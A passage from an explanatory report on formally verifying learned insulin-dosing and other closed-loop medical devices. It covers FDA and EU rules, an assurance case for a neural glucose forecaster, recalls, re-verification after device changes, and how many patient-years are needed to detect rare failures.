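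Cleared devices already have modes that an engineer could verify without a patient model. FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which can run in manual or automated mode. According to Innolitics, after 20 minutes without sensor data, the automated mode switches to a limited one that delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin. A separate Activity feature reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. If the sensor signal failed while a user was out running with Activity on, and the preprogrammed basal rate were the only limit, delivery could rise above the reduced Activity rate while the pump was receiving no glucose readings. An engineer can prove from the software alone whether this is possible. A trial would reveal it only if a participant lost the signal while exercising and someone noticed the change in delivery.

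### FDA guidance on closed loops and learned software

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is final but non-binding guidance that covers insulin systems, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and similar devices. It recommends that manufacturers define the conditions for entering and leaving each mode, which are the guards of a hybrid automaton. Switching between control algorithms should not harm the treatment, and the user should be able to tell which mode is active. The guidance also suggests limiting the total amount delivered, including the part that has not yet taken effect.

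In FDA documents, "verification" means any demonstration that a device meets its specifications, and most of it is testing. In its guidance, the agency asks for verification under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions. It also suggests an analysis that covers all combinations of adjustable settings. A formal verifier can do this by treating each setting as a range of values.

The guidance does not mention formal verification either, but it has a section on "analytical assessments", which use a mathematical model to evaluate a device's performance and stability. Its example is a classical calculation of how much a linear control loop can change before it becomes unstable. A reachability proof or an invariant would fit under the same heading. The manufacturer would have to explain why the method applies, how its simplifying assumptions affect the result, and how the fallback modes compensate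 for them. It would also have to compare the patient model with data not used to build it. The proof for the five-level insulin controller would not easily meet these requirements because it uses a single virtual patient and a simplified meal curve.

For learned controllers, the guidance recommends describing the network, its training and the patients in the data, and discussing the test plan with the agency. Fuller advice is still in a 67-page draft, which covers a device from design to management after launch (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August, the agency also issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative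 AI, a different kind of system from a network that computes insulin doses (FDA, 2026). The agency is seeking public comments on the paper, which is not policy.

### European rules and international standards

The EU's medical device regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest risk class. An independent assessor called a notified body must examine the manufacturer's documentation and clinical evidence before the device goes on sale. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, but the regulation does not require formal methods.

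The AI Act adds duties for learned software, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, but it doesn't require a mathematical proof. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that AI-enabled medical devices remain in the Act's high-risk category after the 2026 amendments. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects a single assessment to cover both the Act and the device regulation. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament says they postponed the high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028 so that the necessary standards can be ready. In December 2026, the maker of a learned insulin controller therefore has to satisfy the device regulation but not yet these parts of the AI Act.

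The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission proposed a simpler device regulation in December 2025, and AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that it would let manufacturers make more use of non-clinical evidence, including computer simulation. This might help manufacturers that submit a proof, which is also non-clinical evidence, if the proposal treats it as such. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that the two laws duplicate and asked for tailored rules for AI devices. This is a negotiating position and does not change the law.

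Manufacturers in both markets also use two international standards. IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the software life cycle. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause and requires more development and testing for the more dangerous classes. It leaves the choice of verification technique to the manufacturer and has no special rules for trained weights. IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiological closed-loop controllers. The FDA's guidance refers to its 2020 edition for fallback modes, disturbance analysis, data logging and the response a controller should achieve, such as how far it may overshoot its target. An engineer could turn these behavioural requirements into a specification, but the FDA does not cite the standard for any method of proof.

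### An assurance case for a learned insulin system

An assurance case is a structured argument that a device is safe. It divides one main claim into smaller claims, states the assumptions behind each and links the smallest ones to evidence. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) notes that the FDA has suggested such cases for medical devices. The paper constructs one for an insulin system in which a neural network forecasts glucose and a separate algorithm computes the dose.

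| Claim | Evidence in the published case | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor and pump are safe | Assumed | A proof of the pump's software, but not of its hardware |
| Dosing is safe if the forecasts are right | Assumed | A closed-loop proof for a stated forecast error |
| The forecasts are accurate | Typical error of 3.03 mg/dL in simulation | Limits on the network's output, but not its error in real people |
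| The forecasts respond correctly to food and insulin | Formal verification of the network | This is the proof |
| The training data represent the patients | Review of the simulated data | Nothing |
| The network stays safe once it is part of the device | Left for later work | A proof of the monitor, alongside trials and surveillance |

The case also marks every point where the argument depends on a patient profile, which can describe one person or a population. The profile determines how long glucose may stay low, how strongly insulin should act, which data train the network, and the resulting network. If a manufacturer extends a device from adults to children, these marks show which evidence it has to produce again.

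Splitting the argument between forecasting and dosing makes each part easier to examine, but the forecasting evidence still has to support the dosing claim. A closed-loop proof of that claim needs the largest forecast error, and the forecasting evidence gives only the average.

Bagheri and colleagues simulated 30 virtual patients for 40 days and discarded ten whose glucose became negative. They trained a small network with two layers of eight units, and later a larger one with layers of 128 and 64 units. Each network forecasts the next 30 minutes from an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data. Their first attempt at verification covered the whole range of inputs in the data and found violations of every property. They then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held.

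One of these properties limits the change in forecast glucose to 20 mg/dL per five-minute step. Verification took about ten seconds for the small network, which satisfied the property for recent readings between 109 and 180 mg/dL, and 16 days for the larger network. Current tools would probably be much faster. But the range of 109 to 180 mg/dL leaves out low glucose. An engineer should take the input range from how people use the device before running the verifier. The assurance case states this range, so an assessor can object to it.

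The two networks also passed different tests. In the first, glucose was between 212 and 230 mg/dL, with no food and a large insulin dose an hour earlier, and the forecast had to end no higher than 230. Only the larger network passed. The second test was similar, but the dose came only five minutes before the forecast, glucose was between 212 and 222, and the forecast had to end below 220. Only the small network passed. This second requirement is doubtful because insulin has barely begun to act after 35 minutes, so the larger network's forecast may have been correct.

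Another requirement, meant to express the delay before insulin works, is plainly wrong as written. It requires that after a large enough dose, forecast glucose be between 70 and 180 mg/dL at the last step and at or beyond those limits at every earlier step. Someone whose glucose is 150 mg/dL when they take a bolus for dinner would break it with normal physiology. The same formula is also used for a requirement about when insulin in the blood peaks, although the network has no output for insulin. An assessor has to read the formula as well as the sentence it came from.

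The data have gaps that verification cannot fill. Only 0.11 per cent of the samples showed low glucose, yet Bagheri and colleagues counted the requirement for patients with frequent glucose problems as met. There were no exercise data, so the case has no evidence for one of the most important modes. The researchers acknowledge this gap and present the case as preliminary.

### Five recalls as a test

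Recalls give some idea of which failures reach patients. Nazzal and colleagues note that software faults frequently contribute to them. US recall notices from 2020 to 2025 include these five:

| Device | Fault | Network verification | Closed-loop verification | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic MiniMed 600 series pumps, 2020 | A broken or missing ring could fail to hold the insulin reservoir in place | No | No | Could warn, probably late |
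| Omnipod 5 app for Android, 2023 | The app ignored a decimal point typed as the first character of a dose | No | Only with the entry screen in the model | Could block some of the errors |
| Tandem t:connect app for iPhone, 2024 | The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery | No | Only with the battery in the model | Could warn |
| Boston Scientific Accolade pacemakers, 2024–2025 | A battery fault could trigger a backup mode that did not pace some patients reliably | No | Yes, for the backup mode | No |
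| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, 2025 | Some sensors gave falsely low readings for long periods | No | No | Only with a second source of readings |

The MiniMed fault was mechanical. If the reservoir moves, the pump can deliver too much or too little insulin whatever the algorithm commands. A check on the body's response might detect that glucose was falling too fast, but the insulin would already be under the skin.

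The Omnipod fault recorded a typed dose of ".5" units as 5. The dosing algorithm worked correctly, so a proof about the algorithm or the loop would help only if the model included the entry screen. A monitor that applied the strict limit on pending insulin would block 5 units at 150 mg/dL, but it has to relax that limit for meals, when 5 units could pass as an ordinary dinner dose. Plain software verification suits this fault best. GlucOS's developers used it to find invalid commands in similar code, and here the property to verify would be that the recorded dose equals the number typed, for every number a user can type.

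The Tandem app communicated with the pump so often that the pump's battery ran down early and the pump could shut off. To catch this in a closed-loop proof, an engineer would have had to add the battery's charge as a continuous variable and state how often the app may connect. That limit would then have become a requirement for the app's developers. Few engineers are likely to have thought of this before the recall.

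Verification of modes fits the pacemaker recall best. The backup mode could mistake signals from other muscles for heartbeats and withhold a pulse that the patient needed. Adding false signals to a model like the one Jiang and colleagues used for their pacemaker would show that the gap between real beats can exceed its limit. This would have exposed the backup mode as unsafe for patients with no reliable rhythm of their own, though it would not have prevented the battery fault. A monitor could not have helped, because the device was already in its backup mode.

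When a glucose sensor reads falsely low, an automated pump withholds insulin. Neither the controller nor a monitor that shares the sensor would detect the error, and a proof that assumes errors of at most 10 mg/dL would not reveal it. Abbott reported seven deaths worldwide that may be linked to falsely low readings. Only a finger-prick test or another sensor could have shown the true glucose level at the time.

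Network verification would have caught none of the faults behind the five recalls, but this is weak evidence against it, because the dosing and pacing algorithms in these devices were conventional or not involved. Five chosen recalls are also not a representative sample. They do suggest that a manufacturer who spent its whole verification budget on the network would miss many causes of harm.

### When the device changes

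A proof applies to one version of a device. The manufacturer may later retrain the network, adapt it to each user, move it to a smaller processor or connect a different sensor. Each change affects a different part of the proof.

| Change | What a tool can re-check | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | The network's properties, and the closed loop if the analysis finishes | How well the new network controls glucose |
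| Personal settings | Nothing to re-check if the proof covered their whole range | Whether the person falls within that range |
| Rounded weights | The properties of the rounded network | Whether the processor computes what the tool assumed |
| A new sensor | The closed loop, with a new error limit and delay | The error limit and the delay |
| A new insulin | The closed loop, with new absorption rates | The absorption rates and clinical performance |

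Retraining is the easiest change to re-verify when the proof treats the network separately from the patient. In the vancomycin proof, the argument about the body doesn't depend on the network's weights, so only the network verifier has to run again after retraining. A reachability proof analyzes the network and the patient together in a closed loop, so the tool must repeat the whole analysis.

US rules already allow a manufacturer to plan for repeating a proof after retraining a network. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make to an AI-enabled device and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, recognizing that AI software may need repeated adjustment, according to the National Law Review. The guidance is not binding and does not require formal methods. But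 a manufacturer could write into its plan that no retrained network goes to users until a verifier has proved the same list of properties again, and that the old network stays in place if the verifier runs out of time. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and the assessor approved at the outset do not require a new assessment.

Personal settings are best verified in advance. If the proof covers every insulin sensitivity from 30 to 75 mg/dL per unit, a clinician can choose any value in that range without a new proof. A controller that learns on the user's phone is harder to verify because its weights may change every night. The phone could send the new network to a server for verification before using it. Otherwise, the safety argument must rely on a monitor whose proof does not depend on the weights.

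Small processors often store weights with fewer digits, a practice called quantization. This rounding can break a property that relies on exact cancellation. The two-unit dosing network never exceeds 2 units because its output is h1 − h2, and both terms rise together. Suppose rounding changes the weight on h2 from 1 to 0.98. At the largest inputs, h1 is 5 and h2 is 3, so the dose becomes 5 − 2.94 = 2.06 units. That excess is small, but such errors can add up in a network with thousands of weights. The engineer should verify the rounded network that the device will run, using the processor's arithmetic in the proof.

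Changing the sensor does not affect the properties proved for the network alone, provided the new readings stay within the verified input range, but it does change the control loop. If the sensor's largest error rises from 10 to 15 mg/dL, the strict rule allows 0.7 units of pending insulin at a reading of 120 instead of 0.8, and a tool can repeat the whole proof with the new error limit. Confirming that 15 mg/dL is the correct limit requires measurements in people. The FDA's accuracy requirements for these sensors mostly specify what percentage of readings must fall close to a laboratory value, which does not give the worst-case error needed for the proof. For a new insulin, the special controls require clinical data or a justification for not providing that data.

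### How many patient-years a rare failure needs

There is a good case for relying on trials and surveillance. A trial tests the device on real bodies, with worn sensors and users who forget to announce meals, including everything the patient model leaves out. Surveillance does the same with far more people. Four of the five recalls above involved faults that a normal proof about the dosing loop would have missed, and users' reports revealed such faults. Time spent on a proof can also delay a device that would prevent far more harm than its rare faults cause.

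The weakness of clinical trials is that they need many people to show that a dangerous event is rare. If the event occurs at a constant rate and a trial of N patient-years records none, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/N per year. A trial in which 168 people use a device for six months gives 84 patient-years, so if no events occur, it excludes only rates above one event per 28 patient-years. Showing that the rate is below one event per 10,000 patient-years takes 30,000 patient-years without any events, or 60,000 people using the device for six months.

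Mode changes easily produce events that rare. Suppose that once a month a user switches on exercise mode soon after a large bolus. On one in 100 of those occasions, the sensor connection fails within the next half hour. A software fault appears only if the connection then returns during a particular few minutes, which has a one in 100 chance. The fault then occurs 12/10,000 times a year for each user, or once in about 830 patient-years. There is roughly a 10 per cent chance that it would occur at all during the 84-patient-year trial. After launch, 500,000 users would encounter it about 600 times a year. A verifier that explores the device's mode logic covers this sequence however rarely it occurs, as it did for the rare late beat in the pacemaker model.

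Half a million users accumulate 30,000 patient-years in about three weeks, but surveillance can reveal a fault soon after launch only if someone can distinguish the cases it causes from those with other causes. Suppose other causes produce five cases of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years, and a fault adds one case per 10,000. The total rises from 500 to 501 cases per 10,000 patient-years. For the extra cases to exceed twice the random variation in the count, the manufacturer would need about 20 million patient-years of data, or 40 years with 500,000 users, even if it knew the background rate exactly. The fault would have caused about 2,000 cases in that time.

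Investigators can find faults much more effectively by examining individual incidents than by counting them. One well-recorded case in which the pump raised its delivery after losing the sensor signal could be enough, which is a strong argument for the event logs that the special controls require. But a patient has to be harmed first, and someone has to suspect the pump rather than what the patient ate. Engineers can often prove the absence of mode-logic faults without a patient model, so it is hard to justify waiting for an injury to reveal them.
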